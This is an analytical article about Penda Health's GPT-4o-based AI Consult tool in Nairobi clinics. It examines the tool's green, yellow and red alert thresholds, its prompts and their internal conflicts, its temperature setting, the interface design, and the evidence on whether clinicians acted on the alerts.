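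Penda has also reported more than 8,000 model calls a day. This is far more than the responses clinicians in the study saw, probably because it includes calls made in shadow mode, which recorded the model's answers without showing them. Penda ran shadow mode for the clinicians who didn't have the tool, to compare the two groups.

The extra calls cost little. Agweyu and colleagues reported a cost of four US cents per patient. If patients in the trial also averaged 7.6 calls, that is about half a cent per call, the same as in version 1.

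The clinician's attention is much scarcer. If every response took ten seconds to read, 7.6 of them would take 76 seconds, more than a tenth of an 11-minute consultation. Most responses therefore have to stay in the background. The number of calls also increases the risk of false alarms. If f is the chance that any one call wrongly returns red and n is the number of calls in a visit, then:

chance of at least one false red alert = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

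At 7.6 calls per visit, a false alarm rate of 5% per call would give 32% of patients at least one false red alert, and a rate of 1% would give 7% of patients one. Both rates are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that calls are independent. But calls in the same visit share much of their text, so a model that misinterprets a note may repeat the mistake across several calls. That would concentrate the false alarms in fewer visits, but the clinicians in those visits would see them repeatedly.

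Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to a patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. Waiting for answers can't account for much of this difference. Even if clinicians had stopped and waited three seconds for every response, that would have added only about 23 seconds, though slower responses in the first month may have added more.

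Visits with few calls to AI Consult took about the same time in both groups, but the difference grew as the number of calls rose. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with the tool's feedback. This is plausible, but clinicians who revise their notes more also generate more calls, so the number of calls is partly a result of longer visits. The trial found almost no difference in consultation time.

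### Notes written after the visit

The design assumes that clinicians type while the patient is with them. Some clinicians at Penda were used to treating the patient first and completing the record later. A patient could collect the medicines before the clinician had entered the prescription, and the model could not check it until then.

When a clinician writes up the whole visit afterwards, all five stages of checking happen after the patient has left the room. This brings back the problem that led Penda to abandon the location-based trigger, often in a worse form. A warning about a missing examination may then be correct but of little use. The clinician could telephone the patient, but acknowledging the alert and carrying on is much easier. Clinicians who do this regularly will learn that red alerts rarely lead to anything, however accurate the model is.

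Late notes also make the tool's effects harder to measure. A clinician who gets an alert after the visit may add a missing detail or correct the diagnosis in the record without changing the patient's care. Physicians who later grade the record could then rate the visit as better.

Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit and to wait for AI Consult's response before sending the patient on. Korom and colleagues write that this was a major change for some clinicians but was essential if they were to act on the advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so some clinicians may have continued to write their notes late.

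AI Consult also encourages longer notes, which are harder to write during the visit. By the end of the rollout, the median note was about 600 characters among clinicians with the tool and 490 among the others. One clinician complained that it "takes much time" because it requires adequate documentation of the history and examination. But short notes can leave out details the tool needs. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, and Penda's reviewers decided that AI Consult could not have helped in three of those cases, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

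Software that takes notes from speech could reduce this burden. Korom and colleagues suggest a version of the tool that clinicians mainly talk to. According to Michigan Public, Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI could draft the notes for the health worker to edit. If the draft appeared during the consultation, the model could check it before the patient left, even if the clinician had typed nothing.

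## How the model chooses green, yellow or red

In AI Consult, GPT-4o chooses a colour by applying written instructions to the patient's record, without a formula or score for severity. Penda's staff wrote the thresholds for yellow and red as sentences in these instructions and can change them. Korom and colleagues published the complete instructions from the rollout study.

### The five prompts

Penda wrote five system prompts, the fixed instructions that the model receives before a patient's details. They cover the chief complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the investigations, the diagnosis and the treatment. When a clinician moves on from a field, the record system sends the prompt for that stage. At the diagnosis stage, for example, the model judges only whether the diagnosis fits the rest of the record.

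Each prompt begins with the setting in Nairobi and the model's task. It then defines green, yellow and red, lists more specific principles, sets the format of the answer, and gives a few sample cases with their correct answers. These sample cases, known as few-shot examples, show the model how to apply a definition whose boundary is hard to put into words. The five prompts contain 16 in total.

Some of the principles supply local facts that a general model might not know. Children under 12 don't need a blood pressure reading. Nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins are the first choices for a urinary infection, while cotrimoxazole is not, because Kenya uses it in managing tuberculosis. Another fact is that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic. It was probably included because version 1 had confused a local cough syrup with an antibiotic.

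The most detailed local rules cover dehydration in young children. In one sample case, a severely dehydrated two-year-old girl weighs 12 kg, so under the rules she should receive 360 millilitres of intravenous fluid in 30 minutes and another 840 over the next two and a half hours. But for most of the conditions that Penda's clinicians treat, the model has to rely on its training.

The model must return exactly one severity, one reason and one action in JSON, a format the record system can read. This makes its answers much shorter than the longest ones in version 1, where comprehensive consultations averaged 364 tokens, or about 270 words, according to a safety review by Agweyu and colleagues. But a record with several problems still gets only one colour, and the model may leave the less serious ones out of its reason.

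The format also puts the colour before the reason. GPT-4o writes its answer in order, so it chooses the colour before writing any explanation. If Penda asked for the reason first, the model could set out the findings and then choose. This would probably add little delay, since the record system needs the complete answer either way.

Every call starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier alerts or of how the clinician responded. When a clinician rejects an alert for a good reason, the model receives that reason only if the clinician writes it in the notes. Otherwise, the next check of the same field may produce the same alert. Ancker and colleagues linked this kind of repetition to alert fatigue.

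### The thresholds at each stage

The table summarizes the definitions, with a sample case from the prompts in italics.

| Stage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and vital signs | Vital signs recorded, no sign of danger. *Mild sore throat, normal readings* | Some vital signs missing or borderline. *Girl of 4 with abdominal pain, arm circumference not measured* | Possible emergency, or no vital signs at all. *Headache and blood pressure of 170/110 at 34 weeks of pregnancy* |
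| Clinical notes | Complete enough for a safe decision. *Mild cough for two days, clear lungs* | Adequate, but more detail would help. *Woman with lower abdominal pain, no menstrual history* | Critical gap or major contradiction. *Lethargic boy of 4 with high fever and severe headache, no neurological examination* |
| Investigations | Suitable tests, none unnecessary. *Strep test for inflamed tonsils* | Useful test missing, or a low-value test ordered. *Pale patient, no blood count* | Essential test missing, or a clearly wrong test ordered. *Severe chest pain, only a stool test ordered* |
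| Diagnosis | Fits the record. *Urinary infection supported by a urine test* | Plausible but unconfirmed. *Appendicitis in a boy of 16 with mild tenderness* | Conflicts with the findings, or a serious condition is missing. *Probable kidney infection entered as a bladder infection* |
| Treatment | Complete and within guidelines. *Nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection* | Acceptable but could be better. *Three days of antibiotics for mild pneumonia, where five are advised* | Unsafe, unnecessary or missing treatment. *Severely dehydrated girl of 2, only paracetamol prescribed* |

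At the first stage, when the model checks the complaint and vital signs, red can mean that the patient is dangerously ill, but at later stages it means that the clinician's record or decisions contain a serious fault. The boy with appendicitis may need surgery, but the model marks his diagnosis only yellow because the clinician already suspects the right illness.

This suits a tool for catching errors, since an interruption is most useful when the clinician has missed something. But it also means a yellow alert can contain urgent advice. The sample answer for the boy recommends an ultrasound or a surgical opinion, and the clinician can leave it unopened. The treatment prompt provides a second check, because failing to make a clearly necessary referral is grounds for red.

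Red also covers problems that deserve correction but rarely endanger a patient that day. At the treatment stage, it applies to antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness and to montelukast, an asthma drug, for a respiratory infection in a patient without asthma. At the diagnosis stage, it applies whenever a blood count shows anaemia that the clinician hasn't listed, as in the tonsillitis case that OpenAI described. Penda evidently wanted red alerts to improve routine care as well as catch emergencies. As a result, a clinician can't tell from the colour alone whether a red alert concerns a possible heart attack or an unnecessary antibiotic.

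Korom and colleagues justify the interruption by arguing that red alerts involve a high probability or severity of harm and are therefore likely to be correct. This reasoning holds only for probability, because a severe harm can still be unlikely. A one-in-ten chance of a heart attack is worth an interruption, even though nine out of ten such alerts would be false alarms.

### A red case: high blood pressure at 34 weeks of pregnancy

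One sample case for the first stage is a 29-year-old woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and has a headache and blurred vision. Her blood pressure is 170/110, her pulse is 105 and her temperature is 37.8 °C. Nobody has recorded her respiratory rate or oxygen saturation.

She meets the criteria for both yellow and red. Missing some but not all vital signs is grounds for yellow. A worrying complaint combined with abnormal vital signs is grounds for red, and so are signs of a severe complication in pregnancy. The correct answer is red, and the stated reason is a possible hypertensive emergency from pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, or eclampsia, in which the woman also has seizures.

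The recommended action is to assess her urgently, test her urine for protein, check her neurological condition and prepare to refer her to a larger facility. The answer does not list the missing measurements. The limit of one severity and one reason helps here because it keeps the clinician's attention on the emergency.

A much simpler program could also catch this case by combining pregnancy with a blood pressure limit. It would apply the same limit every time, whereas Penda's definition refers to "very high BP" and gives no number. The prompt's two examples of red have readings of 170/110 and 180/110. If a pregnant woman had a headache and a reading of 150/100, the model would have to judge whether that was high enough.

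Even if the clinician treats the woman correctly, running the check again would probably return red unless her blood pressure had fallen. At this stage, the model receives only her age, sex, structured history such as pregnancy, vital signs and complaint, so the check doesn't take into account a urine test or a call for an ambulance. An alert about a missing zinc prescription, by contrast, should clear once the clinician prescribes zinc.

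### A yellow case: lower abdominal pain

In a sample case for the clinical notes stage, a 30-year-old woman has had a dull, moderate pain in her lower abdomen for three days. Her vital signs are normal. The clinician has recorded normal bowel movements and mild tenderness, but no guarding or rebound, which can be signs of a surgical emergency. The plan is anti-inflammatory painkillers and a change of diet. The notes don't include urinary symptoms or her menstrual history.

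The alert's color depends on how much those gaps matter. The notes contain no contradiction, and the clinician has examined her abdomen. If appendicitis were possible and that examination were missing, the alert would be red. Penda instructs the model not to flag a missing menstrual history unless it directly affects a decision, such as when pregnancy is possible. The history is relevant here, so green would be too lenient.

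The correct answer is yellow because the notes are mostly complete but lack details that could be relevant to abdominal pain. The action is to ask about frequent or painful urination and the patient's menstrual pattern, to help rule out a urinary infection or a gynaecological cause.

A cautious doctor could argue for red. Lower abdominal pain in a woman of this age can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Penda considers that diagnosis serious enough to make a patient eligible for a next-day follow-up call. In the safety review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues listed a similar failure among the model's major reasoning gaps. The model had not mentioned a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen.

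A yellow alert is easier to justify if a later check would catch the danger. At the investigations stage, a missing pregnancy test could count as an essential omission and trigger a red alert. But a clinician who orders no tests may never type in the investigations field, so this check may never run. The model could still recommend a test when it checks the diagnosis, though uncertainty about a diagnosis usually counts as yellow.

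### Tuning the thresholds

Korom and colleagues found that the tool's usability depended heavily on its thresholds. If the threshold for an alert was too low, testers immediately noticed that there were too many alerts. Penda adjusted the thresholds mainly by editing the prompts, first during testing and then in response to surveys and discussions in the first month of the rollout.

Penda added few-shot examples to make the model stricter about vital signs, so that it would give a red alert when they were missing. Penda did this because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis, and because it considered a history and examination incomplete without them.

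Penda made the model more lenient about missing details in patients' histories because they had set off too many red alerts in early testing. Korom and colleagues say that the model's requests for these details were not unreasonable, but that acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how Penda's clinicians write notes. Penda therefore considered what clinicians could realistically do as well as the risk to patients.

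The notes prompt still shows signs of this change. It has a "dialed-up threshold" for red; for example, a missing sexual history should not trigger a red alert for a mild sore throat. It also contains three instructions not to penalize missing laboratory results, since clinicians usually haven't ordered tests at that stage. The repetition suggests that one instruction was not enough.

Other edits adapted the tool to what the clinics could provide. Penda stopped the model from requesting tests the clinics don't offer and history their clinicians don't routinely collect. If a patient needs a test that only a larger facility performs, the model should recommend a referral in a yellow alert. OpenAI reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, whose blood pressure Penda doesn't routinely take. The exemption for children under 12 addresses this.

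Clinicians' feedback was probably one-sided, since they notice unnecessary alerts but not missed problems. A process that relies on complaints will therefore tend to reduce the number of alerts, whether or not the remaining ones catch enough problems. Penda's stricter rule on vital signs shows that its quality team also pushed for more alerts. Korom and colleagues describe these changes but don't give the number of alerts before and after each one, so it is hard to tell how much any of them helped.

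### Conflicting instructions

The edits also left conflicts in the text. The clearest is in the prompt for the complaint and vital signs, which has three passages on patients with a respiratory complaint whose respiratory rate or oxygen saturation is missing.

| Part of the prompt | Colour |
|---|---|
| Definition of yellow: respiratory complaint without a recorded oxygen saturation or respiratory rate | Yellow |
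| Principle on respiratory rate: either measurement missing in a patient with a respiratory complaint | Red |
| Sample case: boy of 4 with a cough and difficulty breathing, oxygen saturation of 99%, no respiratory rate | Red |

The tuning may explain the conflict. The prompt introduces its sample cases as three scenarios but contains four, two of them red, so Penda probably added one later. If Penda added the case of the boy with the cough so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, it may have forgotten to remove the older instruction from the definition of yellow.

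The model will probably return red for a child much like the boy, because the sample case matches and the principle also leads to red. The answer is harder to predict for an adult with a mild cough, an oxygen saturation of 98% and no recorded respiratory rate. The alert should still be red under the principle and yellow under the definition, but the only sample case is a small child struggling to breathe. The model has no instruction on which part of the prompt takes priority.

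This could affect many visits, since respiratory complaints are common at Penda. If the model usually chose red, clinicians who don't count every patient's breaths would get a pop-up for many ordinary coughs. If it usually chose yellow, they could leave the reminder unopened even for a child with pneumonia. If it switched between the two, similar patients would get different colours, and clinicians might conclude that red doesn't mean much.

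The investigations prompt contains a similar conflict. It gives a routine stool test for a complaint unrelated to the gut as an example of yellow and a stool test for a purely respiratory complaint as an example of red, so a routine stool test for a cough fits both.

The sample case of severe chest pain also fits poorly with the rule about tests that Penda lacks. Its correct answer is a red alert recommending an electrocardiogram, cardiac enzyme tests or imaging. The list of clinic resources given to the physicians who graded visits for the rollout study included neither an electrocardiogram nor cardiac enzyme tests. If those tests require a larger facility, the alert should be yellow under the rule and recommend a referral. The stool test is enough to justify red in this case, but a patient with the same pain and no tests ordered could get red or yellow.

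Some boundaries depend on a single word. If a patient has a fever and a headache and the notes don't mention neck stiffness, a sign of meningitis, the definition calls for yellow. If the headache is severe, the clinician must document whether the neck is stiff, and the sample case of the feverish boy is red. If two clinicians saw the same child and one called the headache "bad" while the other called it "severe", the model might interrupt only the second, who arguably took the symptom more seriously.

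Penda could fix the direct conflicts by choosing one colour for each situation and deleting the other instruction. Ordinary code could also handle some of the checks. Respiratory rate has its own field in the record, so a program can detect when it is blank and return the same colour every time. For that check, the model would only have to recognize whether the complaint was respiratory. Even with a few fixed rules for blank fields, the tool would cover more than Penda's earlier rule-based system, because the model would still check everything else.

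### Temperature and the other settings

Agweyu and colleagues report that Penda set the model's temperature to 0.1 for the trial. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of drawing the most likely word.

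Suppose the model is choosing only between red and yellow. If their probabilities are r and y at a temperature of 1, then at 0.1:

chance of red = r¹⁰ / (r¹⁰ + y¹⁰)

| Chance of red at temperature 1 | Chance of red at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 45% | 12% |
| 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 70% | More than 99.9% |

When one colour is much more likely than the others, the model will almost always give the same colour to the same notes. This is useful in a clinic because the alert should not change from red to yellow when a clinician clicks in and out of a field without changing anything. When two colours are almost equally likely, as they may be under conflicting instructions, the colour can vary even at a temperature of 0.1.

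A low temperature doesn't make the most probable colour correct. If the model wrongly gives red the highest probability for a certain kind of cough, it will return red for that cough nearly every time.

Lowering the temperature can also widen the difference between similar patients. Two adults might have the same cough and no recorded respiratory rate, but clinicians who describe the complaint in different words. If one description gives a 55% chance of red at a temperature of 1 and the other gives 45%, the chances at 0.1 are 88% and 12%. Each patient's colour is more stable, but the two patients are much more likely to get different colours.

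Agweyu and colleagues write that the fixed instructions, severity definitions and examples "supported reproducibility". Penda also kept the trial's prompt under version control, recording each change to the wording. These measures keep the instructions constant but don't remove conflicts within them. The trial paper doesn't report a direct test of reproducibility, which would involve running the same notes through the model many times, then doing so again with small changes in wording.

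The other two settings matter less. Top-p can prevent a model from choosing unlikely words, but Penda left it at 1.0, which excludes nothing. The 1,024-token limit is far more than one reason and one action require. An answer that reached the limit would break off, and the record system might be unable to read it.

It is unclear which release of GPT-4o ran with these settings. Agweyu and colleagues' trial paper dates the model to May 2025, which is after enrolment began. That could be a mistake for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o, but then the trial would have used an older model than the rollout study, whose model OpenAI dates to August 2024. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a public summary of the trial plan from March of that year, doesn't name a version. A new release can respond differently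 to the same instruction, so if Penda changed models during enrolment, the number of red alerts could have changed without any edit to the prompt.

### What the prompts leave to the model

Many of the thresholds depend on what the model treats as normal, because the prompts give no normal range for pulse, breathing or oxygen saturation. Version 1 wrongly flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air contains less oxygen and healthy people have lower readings. The prompts for version 2 don't mention altitude, so the model could make the same mistake.

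Local abbreviations cause similar problems. A clinician using version 1 wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as female genital circumcision. Physicians reviewing version 1 found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 answers, and 14 of those involved a misread abbreviation or drug name. Penda's sentence about Zefcolin prevents one such error, but the prompts contain no general list of local abbreviations or brand names.

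Adding more instructions and examples also carries a risk. The safety review describes a case of "prompt overfitting", in which the model's advice reflected the wording of its prompt more than the patient's needs. The same could happen with version 2. The sample answer for the girl with abdominal pain includes a request for her mid-upper-arm circumference, a measure of malnutrition, although the prompt describes that measurement as recommended but not mandatory for children her age. A model that follows the example closely could return a yellow alert for every young child without an arm measurement, even when the child's weight and height are already recorded.

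## What the clinician sees for each colour

GPT-4o chooses a colour for each answer, and the colour determines what Easy Clinic shows the clinician. Every answer contains a reason and a recommended action, but Easy Clinic shows them automatically only when the colour is red. The table is based on the description and screenshots that Korom and colleagues published.

| Colour | What appears | What the clinician must do | Where the advice is |
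|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | Nothing | In a box that opens with a click |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing | In a box that opens with a click |
| Red | A pop-up window | View and acknowledge it before continuing | Already on the screen |

The displays differ in shape as well as colour, so a colour-blind clinician can tell them apart. The colours were already familiar to Penda's clinicians, who use the same three to classify a young child's mid-upper arm circumference (MUAC), where red means severe malnutrition. A record can therefore contain the words "MUAC green" and still set off a red alert about something else.

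Even a green answer can contain advice. In one visit, a 16-year-old had a fever, a sore throat and a positive test for group A strep, and the clinician diagnosed a strep infection. The model agreed and recommended an antibiotic such as penicillin or amoxicillin. A clinician who saw only the tick would learn that the diagnosis fitted the record, but not which drugs the model suggested.

Agweyu and colleagues note that patients never see the interface, so a red alert need not embarrass a clinician in front of a patient. But a parent also can't ask about a warning the clinician has ignored.

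### What Penda changed after testing

Penda's first design had only the red pop-up, so the tool could either interrupt the clinician or stay silent. Penda wanted to correct many moderately serious problems, but a pop-up for each would have been tiresome, and silence would have withheld useful advice. Testing before the launch showed that clinicians needed a way to receive this advice without an interruption, so Penda added the yellow bell.

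A green tick means that the model has no concerns and the clinician can move on. Before the tick was added, the screen stayed blank in these cases, so clinicians couldn't tell whether the notes were fine or the answer hadn't arrived, and they waited in case a yellow or red alert was coming. The absence of a tick can also be a sign of a slow or broken connection.

Penda meant the tick to confirm that the tool was working without drawing attention, but some clinicians take it as approval. One wrote in Penda's survey that the tool "helps one know when they are on the right track". Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer in NPR's report, compared the tool to a superior who tells her when she is doing well and when she could do better, according to Michigan Public.

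A green tick covers only one stage of the visit, and only what the clinician has typed. After the clinical notes, for example, it means the notes are complete enough for a safe decision, which the clinician may not have made yet. A clinician who treats the tick as approval of the whole visit may check the later steps less carefully.

### Acknowledging a red alert

According to Korom and colleagues, AI Consult is meant to review every visit and major decision, interrupt only when it finds a material risk, and leave all final decisions to the clinician. OpenAI says the tool also takes no action on the clinician's behalf.

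Clinicians have to acknowledge the red pop-up, but here too they can leave their decision unchanged. This makes it weaker than the Harvard practices' hard stops, which clinicians could not override. Korom and colleagues don't mention clinicians having to give a reason for refusing, which some of the Harvard alerts required. Not asking for a reason saves typing, but Penda then can't tell from an acknowledgement whether the clinician disagreed with the alert or closed it unread.

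One reason to let clinicians refuse the model's advice is that they can examine the patient, whereas the model receives only the notes and may misjudge even those. One clinician complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even when the notes recorded that the patient vomited everything. With a hard stop, that clinician might have had to prescribe tablets that would not stay down. Clinicians in the trial also kept full responsibility for treatment, which would be hard to justify if the software could force their decisions.

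Clinicians can also follow the advice in part. A 30-year-old woman had vaginal itching and discharge, but her clinician had ordered only a urine test. A yellow alert suggested a vaginal swab for microscopy, culture and antibiotic sensitivity. The clinician ordered a swab with a Gram stain, which is a stain applied to the sample before viewing it under a microscope. Cultures at Penda are expensive or take longer than the visit, so the simpler test may have been the better choice.

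The version in the trial let clinicians copy parts of the advice into the record. This saves time but makes it easier to improve the notes without changing the care. If an alert recommends advising a mother about dehydration, a clinician can paste that into the plan and forget to tell her. The next check might then return green because the advice is in the record.

Because clinicians are free to refuse alerts, they can also dismiss correct ones. The pop-up makes it harder to dismiss an alert by accident, but the trials that Van de Velde and colleagues reviewed suggest that requiring a response does little to change what clinicians decide.

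### A red alert about metronidazole

The appendix to Korom and colleagues' paper describes one case from alert to correction. A 17-month-old child had developed watery diarrhoea that morning, a day after being treated for vomiting. The stools contained mucus but no blood, and the child had no fever or signs of dehydration. A stool test found no parasites.

The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed oral rehydration salts, zinc and five days of metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some intestinal parasites. The check of the treatment plan returned red. According to the alert, the child had no sign of a parasite that metronidazole treats, so the drug would expose the child to antibiotics unnecessarily. The alert recommended stopping the metronidazole, continuing the fluids and zinc, monitoring the child, and teaching the caregiver which signs of dehydration needed medical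 attention.

The clinician had to acknowledge the pop-up and could have kept the prescription, but removed it. A change like this starts a new model call with the corrected record, which will probably return yellow or green if the correction fixed the problem. Korom and colleagues don't report the second result in this case.

The final record also contains a more precise plan for fluids. The clinician had originally prescribed one sachet of rehydration salts a day, which the alert did not flag, but the final plan was 115 millilitres of solution after every loose stool. For a child of 11.5 kg, that is the 10 millilitres per kilogram that Penda's treatment prompt recommends when there is no dehydration. The clinician may have known the rule or found it in a later answer from the model.

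The alert did not mention the child's pulse of 159 beats per minute, which is fast for a calm child of that age. The vital signs check may have flagged it earlier, but the treatment alert had room for only one reason, which was the metronidazole.

### A yellow alert about missing details

Another child with loose stools, aged 10 months, set off a yellow alert. The child also had mouth sores and oral thrush, but was drinking well and showed no signs of dehydration. The clinician hadn't noted how often the child passed stools or how much.

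The model rated the notes generally sufficient and recommended adding those details to help the clinician assess the risk of dehydration. The clinician then recorded that the child was passing small amounts every four to six hours and that the stools were not watery.

The bell suits this kind of problem. The missing details were useful, but the examination had already given some reassurance, so the child would probably have been fine if the clinician had ignored the bell. The alert did not flag a contradiction in the notes, which said that the loose stools had lasted three days and that they had started the day before. Both statements remained in the final record.

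Korom and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the tool, so the cases don't show how clinicians usually respond to it. In every red and yellow example they print, the clinician made a change in line with the advice.

### The infant with the fast heart rate

The yellow alert about Njeri's four-month-old patient led to a much more serious finding, his congenital heart defect. The specialist started him on medication, and he may need surgery.

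In NPR's story, which Michigan Public carried in July 2026, a yellow box "pops up" on Njeri's screen. That sounds like an interruption, but Korom and colleagues describe a bell that clinicians may ignore. Njeri most likely clicked the bell and NPR left out that step, since clicking it opens a box and the same story explains yellow as "click me". Penda could also have changed the display since the 2025 studies, but no published account mentions this.

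If the bell still worked as it did in 2025, the boy's diagnosis depended on Njeri choosing to open it during a visit she thought was routine, which she might not have done on a busier day.

Yellow was still reasonable given the information in the record. Fever and crying both raise an infant's heart rate, so a fast pulse in a feverish baby often has a harmless explanation. Penda's prompt assigns yellow to mild abnormalities that need follow-up but are not emergencies. The strongest evidence of a heart defect, the whoosh in his chest, came only after Njeri followed the advice.

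Some serious illnesses will therefore begin as yellow alerts even if the model follows its instructions perfectly, because the colour depends on what the notes contain at that moment, and the first sign of a dangerous illness can look much like that of a minor one. The evidence against metronidazole, by contrast, was already in the record. So the design could interrupt a clinician over an unnecessary drug for a child who was fairly well, yet leave advice that uncovered a heart defect behind an optional bell.

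The usual descriptions of a yellow alert don't suggest anything serious. Korom and colleagues call it a moderate concern, Agweyu and colleagues call it a minor issue, and NPR calls it a small problem. A clinician who has learned that yellow means "minor" has less reason to open the alert when the waiting room is full.

### Forced and optional attention

During the first month of the rollout, another infant, who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation, died after a visit to a clinician who had AI Consult. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Red alerts were not reliably visible at that point, and Penda had not yet begun tracking acknowledgements.

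Penda's reviewers judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed the advice. This is a strong argument for forcing clinicians to look at red alerts, but it also shows that the rule works only if the software displays them. A clinic using a similar tool would need to check that each red alert reached the screen.

Pop-ups take up the clinician's time and draw attention away from the patient. They also reduce goodwill towards the tool, and the phrase "rates me red" suggests that some clinicians experience them as a bad mark.

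Making yellow alerts compulsory could also add to alert fatigue, so that clinicians read red alerts less carefully. In a hypothetical group of visits, red alerts flag 10 serious problems, and 2 of the 100 yellow alerts flag others. If clinicians read 80% of the red pop-ups properly and open half of the yellow bells, they learn on average of 8 serious problems from the pop-ups and 1 from the bells, or 9 of the 12.

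If Penda turned the bells into pop-ups and clinicians read 80% of pop-ups properly, they would learn of 9.6 of the 12 serious problems, slightly more than before. But the change would add 100 interruptions, 98 of them about lesser problems. If those interruptions led clinicians to read less than 75% of pop-ups properly, they would learn of fewer serious problems than before.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often clinicians open the bell. If they opened it only one time in ten, compulsory yellow alerts would look more attractive. Neither Korom and colleagues nor Agweyu and colleagues report the actual rate. In the rollout study, clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about one in eight answers, but the published figure combines all three colours. The trial's reviewers examined clinicians' responses to red alerts only.

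Version 1 offers a rough comparison. Clinicians could also skip its button, and Obong'o and colleagues found that they often did. Clinicians probably open the bell more readily, because it appears only when the model has flagged something, while the button gave no sign that there was anything to read. But a clinician who is confident that a baby has a cold may ignore either one.

It is also unclear how much harm has followed when clinicians left the bell unopened. Staff filed seven safety reports about patients of clinicians with AI Consult. In three of them, including the infant's death, following the tool's advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Korom and colleagues describe the alerts in these three cases as "red or yellow" without giving the number of each.

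Penda could learn more from its records of how often clinicians interacted with the tool's recommendations. It could also test a display between the bell and the pop-up, such as a bell with a few words beside it. "Check heart: fast pulse" would take Njeri a second to read and would not stop her from typing. The text would add some clutter, and clinicians might learn to ignore it too. Penda could show this display to half of its clinicians and compare how often each group carried out the recommended check.

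## Whether clinicians act on the alerts

Clinicians have to acknowledge a red pop-up but can do so without changing anything. To learn whether they acted on the alerts, Penda tracked how the alert colours changed during each visit. It also needed to know how often clinicians would have corrected the same problems without an alert.

### Shadow mode and the two rates

During the rollout study, AI Consult also ran in shadow mode for the 49 clinicians who didn't have access to it. The medical record system sent their notes to the model and stored its answers without showing them to the clinicians. Penda could then count the alerts these clinicians would have received and check whether the flagged problems were still there at the end of the visit.

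Korom and colleagues count a visit as "started red" if the model's first answer at any stage was red, and as "left in red" if its last answer at any stage was red.

In one visit from the study, a 26-year-old man had a dry cough, dizziness and fatigue after two weeks of working from 4 a.m. to midnight. The clinician diagnosed an upper respiratory infection and prescribed a tablet that combines a steroid, betamethasone, with a sedating antihistamine. AI Consult showed a red alert with advice to stop the tablet, and the clinician replaced it with nasal drops and cetirizine, a less sedating antihistamine.

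Korom and colleagues give only the red answer, so the other colours in this table are invented. The table has no answer for investigations because the clinician ordered no tests.

| Stage | First answer | Last answer if the clinician changes the drug | Last answer if the clinician keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and vital signs | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Clinical notes | Green | Green | Green |
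| Diagnosis | Green | Green | Green |
| Treatment | Red | Green | Red |
| Whole visit | Started red | Not left in red | Left in red |

In shadow mode, the clinician would not have seen the alert and would probably have kept the drug, so the visit would have counted as both "started red" and "left in red".

One red stage is enough for a visit to count as starting red or being left in red. If each of five checks had an independent 11% chance of returning red the first time it ran, about 45% of visits would start red. A visit counts as left in red whether the clinician resolves three of four red alerts or none of them. A visit can also be left in red without starting red, for example if the clinician adds an unsuitable drug after the first check of the treatment.

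A high left-in-red rate doesn't show why the alerts remained red. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have decided against the advice. Unseen alerts were a real possibility early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The rate also doesn't distinguish good reasons for rejecting the advice from bad ones.

An alert can also stay red after the clinician has done the right thing, as in Penda's sample case of the pregnant woman with very high blood pressure. Clinicians who see sicker patients may therefore have higher rates of alerts that stay red.

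### Results of the rollout

The left-in-red rate fell by about half among clinicians with the tool.

| Share of visits | With the tool, start | With the tool, end | Without the tool, start | Without the tool, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% | 40% |

Most of the improvement came after the first month. During that month, clinicians with the tool ended only slightly fewer visits with a red alert than those in shadow mode, so the pop-up alone had little effect. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring useful advice.

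The later fall happened partly because fewer visits started red and partly because clinicians corrected more of those that did. A rough calculation can separate the two effects if we assume that every visit left in red had also started red. Without the tool, 80–89% of the visits that started red were left in red. With the tool, 35% of visits started red, so at the same rates clinicians would have left 28–31% of all visits in red. They actually left 20%. So about half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from better first entries, and the rest came from corrections after an alert.

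By the same calculation, at the end of the study, clinicians with the tool still left the alert red in more than half of the visits where it started red. They were probably right to reject the advice in some of those visits, and some clinicians may have followed only part of it. In the randomized trial, where Penda added no incentives, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians followed 77% of the reviewed red alerts at least in part, but only 20% in full.

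Left-in-red rates differed widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. Korom and colleagues ranked clinicians by these rates. At the 10th percentile, among the most responsive clinicians, the rate fell from 20% to zero. It also fell considerably at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. At the 90th percentile, among the least responsive, the rate rose towards the end of the coaching period.

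Korom and colleagues suggest that the least responsive clinicians were disengaged. Other possible explanations are that these clinicians had more complex patients, disagreed with the model more often or wrote their notes after the visit. The group had 57 clinicians, so the least responsive tenth is only five or six people, and they may not have been the same people each week.

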